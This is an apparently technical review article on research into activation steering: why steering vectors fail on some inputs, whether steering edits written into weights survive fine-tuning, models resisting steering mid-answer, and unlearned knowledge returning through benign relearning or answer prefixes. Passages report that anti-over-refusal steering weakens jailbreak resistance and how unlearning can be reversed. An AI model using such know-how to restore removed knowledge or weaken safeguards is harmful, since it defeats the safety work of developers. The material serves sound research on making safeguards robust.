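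3. While the model answers a new question, add the result to its activations in the same layer, multiplied by a chosen strength λ.

In symbols,

v = average(positive activations) − average(negative activations)

new activations = old activations + λv.

A negative λ steers away from the behaviour. Researchers label the target answer (A) about half the time, so the vector does not just encode a letter.

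Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how steering can fail. Suppose three training questions have the differences in the table, and the steering vector is their average, (1, 1). Suppose also that each question responds only to movement along its own difference. The effect of steering on a question is then the dot product of the steering vector and that question's difference, which is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

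| Question | Positive minus negative activations | Effect of adding (1, 1) | Cosine similarity with (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | (4, 0) | +4 | 0.71 |
| Second | (2, 2) | +4 | 1.00 |
| Third | (−3, 1) | −2 | −0.45 |

The average effect is +2, but steering makes the result on the third question worse. Under these assumptions, the average effect on the training questions always equals the squared length of the vector, here 1² + 1², so it can't be negative however much the differences vary between questions. If all three differences had been (1, 1), the vector and the average effect would have been the same, but steering would have improved the result on every question.

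### The spread across inputs

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined results for individual questions as well as averages. They applied this recipe to Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat with 40 datasets, most of them about a model's personality or its attitudes to AI risk. For each held-out question, they subtracted the other answer's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) from the target answer's logit. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the question's steerability, and a negative slope means the vector has the opposite of the intended effect on that question.

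Steerability varied widely within every dataset. For some questions it was negative, meaning the vector moved the model away from the intended behaviour, and in several datasets this happened for nearly half the questions. Where typical steerability was low, the questions often fell into two clusters, sometimes with negative steerability in one of them. These questions came from the same datasets as the training examples and had the same format, so a vector can fail without any distribution shift.

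Part of the variation came from the answer format. On one dataset the models were easier to steer when the target answer was (B), on another when it was (A), and in general they were easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No". These biases appeared even though the training examples were balanced between the options. Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter wouldn't remove them either, because the bias is in how far steering moves the answer. These biases explained much of the variation on some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained on others.

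Tan and colleagues then changed the prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the user's message or in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). They steered with vectors from a different prompt setting. Steering usually still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well before. The rank correlation between the old and new settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average, though, steering was weaker, especially in Qwen.

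Vectors transferred somewhat better between two settings when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both. The relationship was weak, with correlations between the difference in behaviour and the success of transfer of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. It is still inconvenient, because people often steer a model to get behaviour it does not normally show.

### Predicting success from the training activations

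The datasets that steered well in Llama mostly steered well in Qwen too, with a correlation of 0.77. This suggests that success depends largely on the behaviour and the examples used to represent it. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, analysed Llama 2 7B Chat's activations on 36 of these datasets and found that those scoring higher on either of two measures were more reliably steerable. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each example's activation difference and the steering vector, which is only 0.42 in the table above. The second is separability, meaning how little the positive and negative activations overlap along the steering direction.

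Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found the same pattern in six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, on 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

squared length of the steering vector / (variance of positive activations + variance of negative activations),

which had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. Some correlation is to be expected, because a longer vector gives a bigger push. But directional agreement ignores length and did nearly as well, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.82 depending on the model.

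They also built artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction. In these activations, the ratio closely tracked how well the steering vector matched that direction (0.91) and had little to do with how many other features were active. This suggests that a low ratio in a real model is a sign that the averaging has missed the concept's direction. The evidence from real models is only correlational and comes from multiple-choice answers.

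A steering vector's performance may also depend on whether the model has already seen the examples used to build it. *Genesis Steering* (2026) selected the examples most likely to have been in the training data of Tülu-3-8B. Vectors built from them steered that model better than vectors built from random examples, but only by 0.009 to 0.014, which could be chance. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had not been trained on them, the same examples did clearly worse than random ones. Examples that work well for one model may therefore work poorly for another.

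Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Steering vectors rely on the linear representation hypothesis, that each concept has one direction throughout activation space. As Tan and colleagues point out, success on familiar prompts is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance. A vector that follows the curve near the training examples may point in the wrong direction farther from them.

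Low agreement could also have causes other than a curved representation. The dataset might mix several behaviours that the model represents separately, each with its own straight direction, or its examples might be poor. Developers can use Braun's measures to identify vectors that are likely to fail, but not to determine which of these causes is responsible.

### A cylinder around each prompt

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea that every concept has a direction but drops the assumption that independent concepts lie at right angles. A space with d dimensions can hold at most d directions at right angles to each other, so if a model represents more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap. Steering along one of these then affects other concepts as well.

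A model's activations on a prompt change when the prompt includes an instruction to express some concept. The line between the activations with and without the instruction is the axis of the cylinder, and moving along it is the cleanest way to introduce the concept. A steering vector averaged over other prompts will usually point somewhat off this axis. According to the hypothesis, the size of the off-axis part affects how soon the concept appears as steering gets stronger, and how soon the text becomes incoherent. The direction of the off-axis part around the axis determines whether it helps or hinders. The concept appears early in some sectors and late or not at all in others.

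Someone who knows the axis can calculate the size of the off-axis part but cannot tell which sectors will help, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis. For example, if three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a difference of (1, 1) could be one unit of the third concept or one unit of each of the other two. The same off-axis push might help in one case and hinder in the other.

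Gao and colleagues tested this with 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 2 7B Chat. When they shrank the off-axis part of a vector, the concept needed stronger steering to appear, and the text stayed coherent for longer. Across pairs of prompts, they found practically no correlation (−0.034) between how similar the axes were and how similar the steering strengths were at which the concept began to appear, though the two should be related if the axis determined everything.

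The first result shows that the off-axis part affects the output, as the hypothesis predicts. The second result counts against the simple model in the table above, in which two questions with the same difference respond identically. It is weaker evidence for sectors, because errors by the judge model that decided when a concept had appeared would also push the correlation towards zero.

Gao and colleagues doubt that separability reliably predicts steering, and cite other work in which it did not. Their findings and Braun's can both be true. Braun's measures compare whole datasets, and the cylinder explains why the effect of steering on a single prompt remains unpredictable even when the average effect across a dataset is predictable.

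### Different vectors with the same effect

If a vector steers well, it is tempting to conclude that its direction is the model's representation of the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this does not follow. For a small push, the change in the model's output is about

λ × J × v,

where J, the Jacobian, is a table of how strongly each output responds to each activation. If J gives zero for some direction n, then v and v + n have the same effect, and so do v + 2n, v + 3n and so on. No test of the outputs can tell which of them is the "real" direction.

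If a model has two activations, x and y, and its output is x + y, then adding (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) to them raises the output by 2. On a prompt where the output is x alone, the same vectors raise it by 2, 1 and 0. In a real model, too, the way the output depends on the activations changes from prompt to prompt, so two vectors that perform equally well in testing could have different effects on new prompts.

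Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector and had classifiers score the text for the trait. The difference in scores, measured as Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores), averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Values below 0.2 conventionally count as negligible. Vectors from two extraction methods also had similar effects, though their cosine similarity ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

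These vectors were interchangeable for the trait scores, but not for the output as a whole. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random vector as long as the steering vector, the next-token logits moved 54% to 105% as far as steering itself had moved them. They note that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits further still. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, replacing a vector with a random one of equal length covers about 1.4 times the distance of adding one. That alone would make the change from adding about 0.71 times the change from replacing, and in Qwen it was 0.67 to 0.73 times. So the added vectors changed a great deal about the output that the trait classifiers did not measure.

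Braun's results fit the weaker conclusion. Seven ways of wording the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in an earlier workshop paper from the same project, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that all seven had a positive effect on average, but the effect of each varied greatly from one input to the next.

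Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested whether equivalent steering vectors remain equivalent on new prompts. They compared each vector with an altered version on the original kind of prompt, on new topics and in new genres, and found no breakdown in equivalence. This is limited evidence against the idea that any change of subject or style disrupts steering, because the test only compares two vectors with each other, and two vectors that had both stopped working would still match. The differences were also larger here than in the main experiment. For truthfulness and agreeableness, they reached about 0.7 even on the original kind of prompt, which the researchers attributed to noisy classifiers.

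### Safety that gives way only under attack

A steering vector can keep its intended effect on new prompts and still damage the model's other behaviour on them. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) studied steering meant to reduce over-refusal, where a safety-trained model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Besides the intended effect, they checked whether the model kept its general abilities, still refused harmful requests, and still refused them when they came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safeguards.

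One study tested five steering methods on four models with two to eight billion parameters. Most of the methods made the models more willing to answer harmless requests, including requests from a dataset not used to build the vectors. The models mostly kept their general abilities and their refusals of plainly harmful requests, but every method made every model less resistant to jailbreaks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of safe answers to harmful requests without a jailbreak was 97% before steering and 87% to 98% after, depending on the method. With jailbreaks, it fell from 55% to between 25% and 36%.

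Goyal and Daumé had tried to prevent this. They included refusals of harmful requests among the examples of good behaviour, and one method removed any component of the vector that lay along the direction for genuine refusal. The results were similar without these precautions. A developer who tested refusals only on ordinary harmful requests would have approved most of these vectors.

The researchers attribute the failure to how close the activations for harmful requests with jailbreaks are to those for harmless requests in a two-dimensional projection. A vector that makes the model more compliant with harmless requests therefore also makes it more compliant with harmful ones with jailbreaks. If so, this is a case of entanglement, in which one direction serves both functions.

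A simpler possible explanation is that steering pushes the model equally far towards compliance on every request, but changes the outcome only when the model was already close to complying. The model could be close to complying with jailbroken requests and far from complying with plain harmful ones. This would fit the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which resisted jailbreaks best before steering and generally lost less of that resistance than the 8B model. Measuring the change in refusal probability on each kind of request, and not just whether the model refuses, would help separate the two explanations.

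Steering can also change behaviour that has little to do with refusal. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) steered three models with five methods and tested many behaviours that the steering had not targeted. Reasoning hardly changed. Social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, were among the most affected, and the worst decline was 76%. Steering models away from contradicting a supplied text moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. Even the direction of a side effect can depend on the model, so each model has to be checked separately.

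### Does heavier training make steering less reliable?

Longer pretraining appears to make models easier to steer, even though it made OLMo-1B more sensitive to changes in its weights. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) steered checkpoints of the open model CrystalCoder towards six emotions, after giving each checkpoint a little instruction training. Steering towards anger had no clear effect until about 68% of the way through training, and then its effect rose sharply. Before that point, the model could already express anger when a prompt called for it, so this ability alone was not enough for steering to work. She, Li and colleagues link the change to concepts becoming easier to separate with a straight line, as Braun's measures would also predict. Sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later than anger, and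 only weakly.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted working vectors much earlier, after 0.22% of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining for some character traits, though humour barely emerged by the end. They set the steering strength as a fraction of the activations' typical size, which changes a lot during pretraining. The study by She and colleagues used one fixed strength for every checkpoint, which could be too strong for one and too weak for another. The two studies also used different models and concepts, so steering strength may not fully explain the different results.

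Both studies found that more pretraining generally made the vectors more effective. Vectors from later OLMo-3 checkpoints had larger effects on the finished chat model, and the same was broadly true of another open model, Apertus-8B. Even the earliest vectors worked on the finished OLMo-3 model, though their cosine similarity with the final ones was only about 0.3. This further suggests that quite different vectors can steer towards the same trait.

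Post-training has mixed effects on steering. In OLMo-3, SFT made the model harder to steer towards rudeness but easier to steer towards malice and flattery. DPO then weakened steering towards malice and flattery, perhaps because it had trained the model to avoid them. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) found that a vector from a pretraining checkpoint made a fine-tuned model more truthful than a vector from the chat version did, but steering also made the model less fair and less robust.

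The most direct evidence that later training makes steering worse comes from *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper on social bias by Raedler, Li and colleagues. They found that steering suppressed stereotyped answers in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated answers, a difference that an overall score can hide. They hypothesise that fine-tuning squeezes activations into fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more. The study concerns one kind of behaviour and compares models before and after fine-tuning, so it does not show that the damage grows with the amount of training.

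The claim that heavier training makes steering less reliable has little support so far, because none of these studies tracked reliability in Tan and colleagues' sense across training. They measured average effects, which can rise while the share of inputs steered the wrong way stays the same or grows. Researchers could test the claim by measuring steerability for each question at each OLMo-3 checkpoint, on ordinary and altered prompts, with steering strength scaled to the activations.

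## Steering that stays in the weights while the behaviour returns

A steering vector normally works only while the software running the model keeps adding it. A developer who releases a model's weights doesn't control that software, but can write a steering direction into the weights. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an edit survives when the model is later fine-tuned. The edit stayed almost intact in the weights, but in some models the old behaviour came back.

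### Writing a direction into a matrix

One of their edits made answers shorter. They computed a direction for brevity from prompts with and without an instruction to answer briefly. Then they changed the matrices through which layers add their results to the model's activations:

new W = W + a × d(dᵀW).

Here d is the brevity direction, scaled to length 1, and a is the strength of the edit. dᵀW is a list with one number for each input to the matrix, which measures how strongly that input pushes the activations towards brevity. The edit multiplies every number in the list by 1 + a and doesn't change the matrix's effect in directions perpendicular to d. If a matrix has two inputs and the list is (2, 1), an edit with a = 0.5 changes it to (3, 1.5).

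Because a matrix only multiplies its inputs, the edit strengthens an existing push towards brevity and does nothing where there is none. Adding the same steering vector on every prompt, by contrast, would take a separate bias term.

A strength of 1 in every layer made the models' output degenerate. Glass and colleagues therefore used an automatic search to choose a strength for each layer, looking for settings that shortened answers but barely changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts.

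### Two kinds of further training

They edited five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and then trained all the weights further. One copy of each model was trained with SFT on 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions and answers. Another was trained for about 420 steps with RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model trained on human preferences scores the answers. The table shows the average answer length, in tokens, for 300 prompts that call for a long explanation but also ask for a very brief answer.

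| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Edited, then RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

After RLHF, every edited model still gave short answers. RLHF shortened the unedited models' answers only from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens on average, so the edit accounts for most of the brevity. After SFT, the Llama models kept their brevity, Qwen lost most of it and SOLAR lost all of it.

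A second edit, which made the models refuse less often, lost 69% of its effect on average after SFT and 2% after RLHF. Glass and colleagues attribute this to the training data. They estimate that 0.1% of OpenOrca's answers are refusals, which would be about 260 examples here, and these directly train the models to refuse. Few examples train them against giving short answers. This explanation implies that an edit persists unless the new training data contradict it.

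That fits the averages, but it doesn't explain SOLAR's brevity result. There is also no control for how SFT on OpenOrca changes the length of an unedited model's answers. In two of the Llama models, SFT made answers even shorter than the edit had, so the data may be changing answer length independently of the edit. The RLHF runs also used a tenth of SFT's learning rate and fewer than half as many steps, which could be why they did so little damage. Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods, and say a proper test would vary the share of contradicting examples and keep everything else the same.

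### How much of the edit came back

To measure the edit itself, they compared the length of the list dᵀW at three points:

recovery = (length after fine-tuning − length after edit) / (original length − length after edit).

A recovery of 0% means the direction is as strong as the edit left it, and 100% means it is back to its original strength. Recovery averaged 0.4% and stayed below 2% in all 20 runs. For brevity after SFT, it was at most 0.1%, including for SOLAR, whose answers had fully returned to their original length. Across the runs, recovery of the edit and recovery of the behaviour were not significantly correlated (0.23).

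This measure covers only the list's length, so fine-tuning could have changed the numbers in it a lot without changing the measure. Glass and colleagues therefore looked at the update too. In the two-input example, undoing the edit means adding (−1, −0.5) to the list. An update of (−0.1, 0.2) changes the list but undoes none of the edit, because it is perpendicular to (−1, −0.5). The real updates were similar. They were 2.9 times as large along the edited direction as along random ones, but their mean cosine similarity with the original list was only 0.071. Measured over whole matrices, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of any edit.

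The cosine comes from six runs with the refusal edit and none with brevity. Two unrelated vectors of several thousand numbers typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. This one is slightly higher than that, so the updates pointed slightly towards undoing the edit.

The size of the fine-tuning updates matters more than their angle. Along the edited direction, the average update was only 1.2% as long as the original list, so even an update pointing straight back could have undone only a small part of a large edit. The low recovery is expected, because ordinary fine-tuning moves weights very little. It is more surprising that such small changes, spread over the whole model, brought the old behaviour back.

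### Other routes to the old behaviour

Fine-tuning can cancel an edit's effect without changing the edited matrix. Suppose the two inputs in the example are (3, 0). The matrix then pushes towards brevity by 6 before the edit and by 9 after it. If training changes earlier layers so that they send (2, 0) instead, the push returns to 6. Training could also make later layers respond less to the brevity direction, or let another direction control answer length.

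Glass and colleagues did not find out which of these happened. They measured only the kinds of matrix they had edited, leaving out the input embeddings and the matrices that determine what the attention layers attend to. They also don't know whether the models reused existing mechanisms or formed new ones. They suspect that the recovered behaviour no longer depends on the edited direction, and they could test this by steering along that direction again.

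Knowledge editing, which alters a few layers to change particular facts, provides better evidence that an edit can fail while its weights stay fixed. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited 100 facts in Llama 2 and then fine-tuned only the layers they had not edited. The edits' success rate fell from 96% to 72%, and with 1,000 facts it fell from 100% to 60%. The paper's tables give inconsistent figures for the damage from fine-tuning every layer, so it is unclear whether leaving the edited layers alone protects the edits at all.

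Fine-tuning did not always return the edited models to their original answers. In one case, an edit had changed a model's answer about the city where an artist worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London.

Language models can partly compensate for disabled components even without further training. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was disabled, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation across many later layers, though it was imperfect and noisy. Fine-tuning might strengthen this existing ability, which would help explain how small weight changes can restore a behaviour.

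### What fine-tuning can express that steering cannot

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares changing weights with steering activations mathematically. If a matrix W receives the activations h, changing the weights by ΔW adds ΔW × h to the output, while steering the activations by Δh adds W × Δh. Steering can imitate the weight change if these are equal, but the required Δh depends on h, so a fixed vector can only match an average. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) takes such an average to derive steering vectors from fine-tuned weights.

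Where the steering happens also matters. A feed-forward layer computes a set of features and multiplies them by a final matrix. Fine-tuning can change that matrix, but steering before the layer can't do the equivalent. Steering after the layer can make up for this, but it receives only the sum of the layer's input x and its output F(x), because the skip connection has already added them.

Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a layer where F(x) is x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The table applies their example to two inputs. "Scaling" stands for a trained method that depends on the activations, which they also count as steering.

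| Input x | Original: x + F(x) | Fine-tuning: x + 2F(x) | Scaling: 2 × (x + F(x)) | Fixed vector: x + F(x) + 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| −2 | −2 | −2 | −4 | −1 |

Fine-tuning changes the output for the positive input but not for the negative one, which neither form of steering can do. But fine-tuning this layer can't double both outputs, because it doesn't change the x that bypasses the layer. Using both methods together can produce any combination of x and F(x). These limits apply to a single layer that cannot reproduce x by itself, and fine-tuning a whole model can change the output in many more ways. The match between the two methods also holds only for small changes.

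In practice, the gap between steering and fine-tuning is often small. Adila and colleagues trained steering after every layer and came within 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average across six benchmarks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained only one fixed vector per layer. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, their accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% without adaptation.

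They also replaced LoRA's effect with its average over all inputs. This kept about 85% of the gain on these tasks but 74% on arbitrary ciphers and lookup tables that the model could not have learned beforehand. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found a similar limit in image models, where fixed vectors reproduced the gains from reinforcement learning but did not fully match SFT when it taught a model to draw a new subject.

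Gröger and colleagues found that full fine-tuning, too, moves the activations for different inputs in nearly the same direction. This suggests that SFT may have offset the edit in SOLAR by adding a roughly constant push away from brevity. If so, subtracting the average change in activations that SFT caused should make the answers short again. If they stayed long, SFT's effect on length would have to depend on the input in ways that a fixed vector cannot express.

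### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A model can sometimes recover from steering without any training, while the vector is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and academic topics while using sparse autoencoder features to steer them towards something unrelated. They chose steering strengths meant to lower the average score of a first attempt to 30 out of 100. Asked about probability, Llama-3.3-70B began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then said it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation, though with a stray reference to optics.

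Such recoveries are rare. Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and it restarted and improved in 3.8% of all answers. The other models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted in at most 1.2%. Size may not be the reason, because the models also differ in design and training. The researchers picked the layer to steer in Llama-3.3-70B partly because it showed the effect clearly, so 3.8% may be too high. But they counted only explicit restarts, which would miss any case where a model returned to the topic without announcing it.

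Several controls support the finding:

- Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.
- Vectors built from Wikipedia articles gave a success rate of 3.6%, so the effect does not depend on sparse autoencoders.
- Disabling 26 features associated with self-correction cut restarts by a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.5%. Successful recoveries fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, whereas disabling random features of similar activity left them at 4.2%.
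- On 20 new prompts, disabling the 26 features or subsets of them cut successful recoveries by 30% to 45%.

About half of the 26 features were no more active, or even less active, on off-topic text, so they don't cleanly detect when the model wanders off topic. The model can restart without detecting the steering inside itself, because reading off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases and improved in about 95% of those. Steering makes restarting harder: in a matched comparison, the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases and improved in about half of those.

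It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic afterwards. On a separate relevance scale, steered text scored 8.7 with no on-topic text before it, 30.4 after a substitute on-topic passage, and 54.5 after a natural restart. The model's own correction may provide better context than the substitute passage, or some internal process may help the model resist the steering.

This is probably not how SOLAR's long answers returned, because a short answer to a request for brevity, unlike an off-topic answer, contains no visible mistakes that a model can react to.

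Prompting can make restarts more common. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose to 31.7% and successful recoveries to 14.8%. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the share of restarts that improved the answer did not rise.

Training a model to notice steering can make it easier to steer. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) taught models to report when a steering vector was present, then steered them towards wrong answers to factual questions. Gemma 2 9B gave the intended wrong answer 39.6% of the time, up from 14.1% before the training. Part of the reason is that strong steering often made the untrained models incoherent, so they gave no clear answer. The training also damaged Gemma more broadly, lowering its MMLU score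 from 73.9% to 51.1%.

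## Unlearned knowledge that comes back

Glass and colleagues' edits stayed in the weights, but later training sometimes brought back the behaviour the edits had suppressed. Unlearning often fails in a similar way. The model stops giving the unwanted answers, but so much of the knowledge remains in its weights that a little harmless training, or even rounding the weights, can bring those answers back.

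An unlearning task has two datasets. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. Researchers often use invented facts so that they can compare the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set. They fine-tune one copy of a model on the invented facts and make it unlearn some of them, then fine-tune another copy without those facts. TOFU, a popular benchmark, uses 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors.

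Such tests may make unlearning look easier than it is. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that models that handle both images and text lost pretrained knowledge more slowly than knowledge added by fine-tuning. A developer can remove fine-tuned facts without harming older abilities by restoring the weights from before fine-tuning, but there is no such shortcut for pretrained knowledge.

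### Three ways to unlearn

Most methods minimise

forget loss + λ × retain loss,

where λ sets how strongly training protects the retain set. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, sort twelve methods into three families according to their forget loss.

The first family pushes the model's outputs away from the original ones. Gradient ascent does this by running training in reverse, moving the weights to raise the usual loss on the forget set. That loss has no upper limit, so the method can go on until the model produces nonsense. Negative preference optimization (NPO) instead minimises

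(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p is the probability the model now gives a forgotten answer, p₀ is the original probability and β is a setting. Once p is far below p₀, this loss is close to zero and the push fades.

The second family scrambles activations. Its best-known method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that one layer's activations move towards a random vector on forget-set text and stay near their original values on other text. The third family trains the model to refuse questions about the forget set, with a reply such as "I don't know".

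All these losses depend on the model's current outputs or activations, and none measures how easily further training could restore the knowledge. Even for current outputs, Fan and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests often overstate unlearning success compared with questions the model answers in its own words. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) asked models for the same information in different languages and scripts, and how much the models seemed to have forgotten varied substantially.

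### A near-perfect imitation that relearns faster

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, came close to creating an unlearned model that would pass every such test. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages, until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero and its outputs showed no more knowledge of Korean than the English-only model's.

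When the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. They got the same result with arithmetic, where the forget set was multiplication and division and the retain set was addition and subtraction.

They also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. The two imitators had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference in how quickly they learned Korean must have come from their starting weights. Like Kumar and colleagues' two skulls, they had different internal structures despite their matching outputs.

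### Forgotten names and similar questions

Lee and colleagues retrained their models on the forget set itself. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of benign relearning, in which the new data do not contain the forgotten answers. The researchers used gradient ascent to make a small model unlearn ten TOFU authors, then fine-tuned it on questions about those authors that never mentioned one chosen book by each. After light unlearning, the model could again name the missing books more than 70% of the time. More unlearning made recovery harder. In a similar test on the Harry Potter novels, a model that had answered a question about Hermione Granger with "Emily" gave the right name again after training on excerpts that left her out.

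Hu and others later built a benchmark, BLUR, which seemed to show that unlearned models recover more knowledge when they are trained on text closer in topic to what they forgot. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found two problems with this comparison. The datasets differed in size, so one pass through each gave different amounts of training. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a score taken at the end could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of training steps and used the best score, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For Harry Potter trivia, "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much knowledge as passages about Harry.

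They suspected that shared sentence form mattered more than shared topic. To test this, they took a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters that had been fine-tuned on all the TOFU authors, made it unlearn ten of them, and checked whether it could still give their full names. They then fine-tuned it on one of two datasets:

- **Same topic:** other questions about the ten authors, such as where they were born.
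- **Same form:** questions asking for the full names of different authors.

They measured the similarity of two sentences as

1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one into the other / length of the longer one).

The average similarity to the forgotten questions and answers was 0.45 for the same-form set and 0.23 for the same-topic set. The table shows how many of the forgotten names the model gave after relearning.

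| Relearning steps | Same topic | Same form | Model that never saw the ten authors, either set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The last column shows that the model could not have worked out the names from the new data. The zeros for the same-topic set are striking because its questions contain the forgotten names. The test is small, though. The rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests it used about ten names.

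A question about another author's full name also asks for the same kind of fact, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of wording. A second test, on what Llama 2 had learned about Harry Potter in pretraining, does not isolate it either. Training on questions of the same form about other fiction, such as Frodo Baggins's birthday, restored good answers to ten Harry Potter trivia questions. Training on encyclopaedia-style passages about Harry Potter had little effect, although the passages contained at least partial answers to five of the ten questions. But some scores rose above the original model's, so the model probably also learned from the trivia how to answer such questions well.

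### Suppressing the sentence and sparing the name

Yoon and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning suppresses the standard wording of an answer more than the fact inside it. Gradient ascent raises the total loss over all the tokens of an answer. If 20 tokens are standard wording, such as "The full name of the author is", and five are the name, raising the loss on each standard token by 5 adds 100 to the total even if the name's loss stays the same. In the experiments, the loss on the standard wording rose faster than the loss on the names.

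The researchers then gave the unlearned model the opening of the answer, up to the word "is", and it completed the answer with the correct name about 90% of the time without any retraining. Fine-tuning on other authors' names probably works the same way, by making the opening likely again so that the name can follow. On the unlearned model, gradients from the same-form set were also much closer to gradients from the forgotten examples than gradients from the same-topic set were.

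Their remedy is to have GPT-4o rewrite each question in a different style before unlearning, for example as a remark about a geology writer born in Karachi followed by "do you happen to know their name?" This lowered the similarity between the same-form questions and the forget set from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on the rewritten questions, the same-form set no longer restored any names, and neither did supplying the opening of the answer. The rewritten questions still asked for the same facts, so this is better evidence that wording matters.

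Unlearning also took fewer steps and did less damage. The model averaged 0.31 on the authors it was supposed to remember, compared with 0.16 after ordinary unlearning.

Huang and colleagues found that refusals wore off fastest when the model had learned them in one fixed wording. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, refusal-based unlearning was the least durable kind, and models recovered nearly all the unlearned knowledge in a few steps.

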